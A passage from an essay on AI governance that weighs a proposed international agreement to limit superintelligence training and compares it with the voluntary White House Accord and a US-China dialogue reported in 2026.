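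This is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away would see little benefit in handing over such powers now, especially as the halt could delay new medicines and other useful inventions. Waiting, however, could make more invasive measures necessary. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control who runs it as well as controlling training. Developers have trained much more capable models in the year since the draft appeared, so its limits would already come later than planned.

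Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Four days earlier the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

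As reported, neither arrangement limits training or lets foreign inspectors count chips. They might still be useful first steps, since Scher and colleagues also propose a gradual version of their plan that begins with transparency and trust-building measures. An auditor could help a government learn what its own companies are doing. But the auditor would check companies that had agreed to it, whereas the draft agreement has to detect a project that a government is trying to hide.
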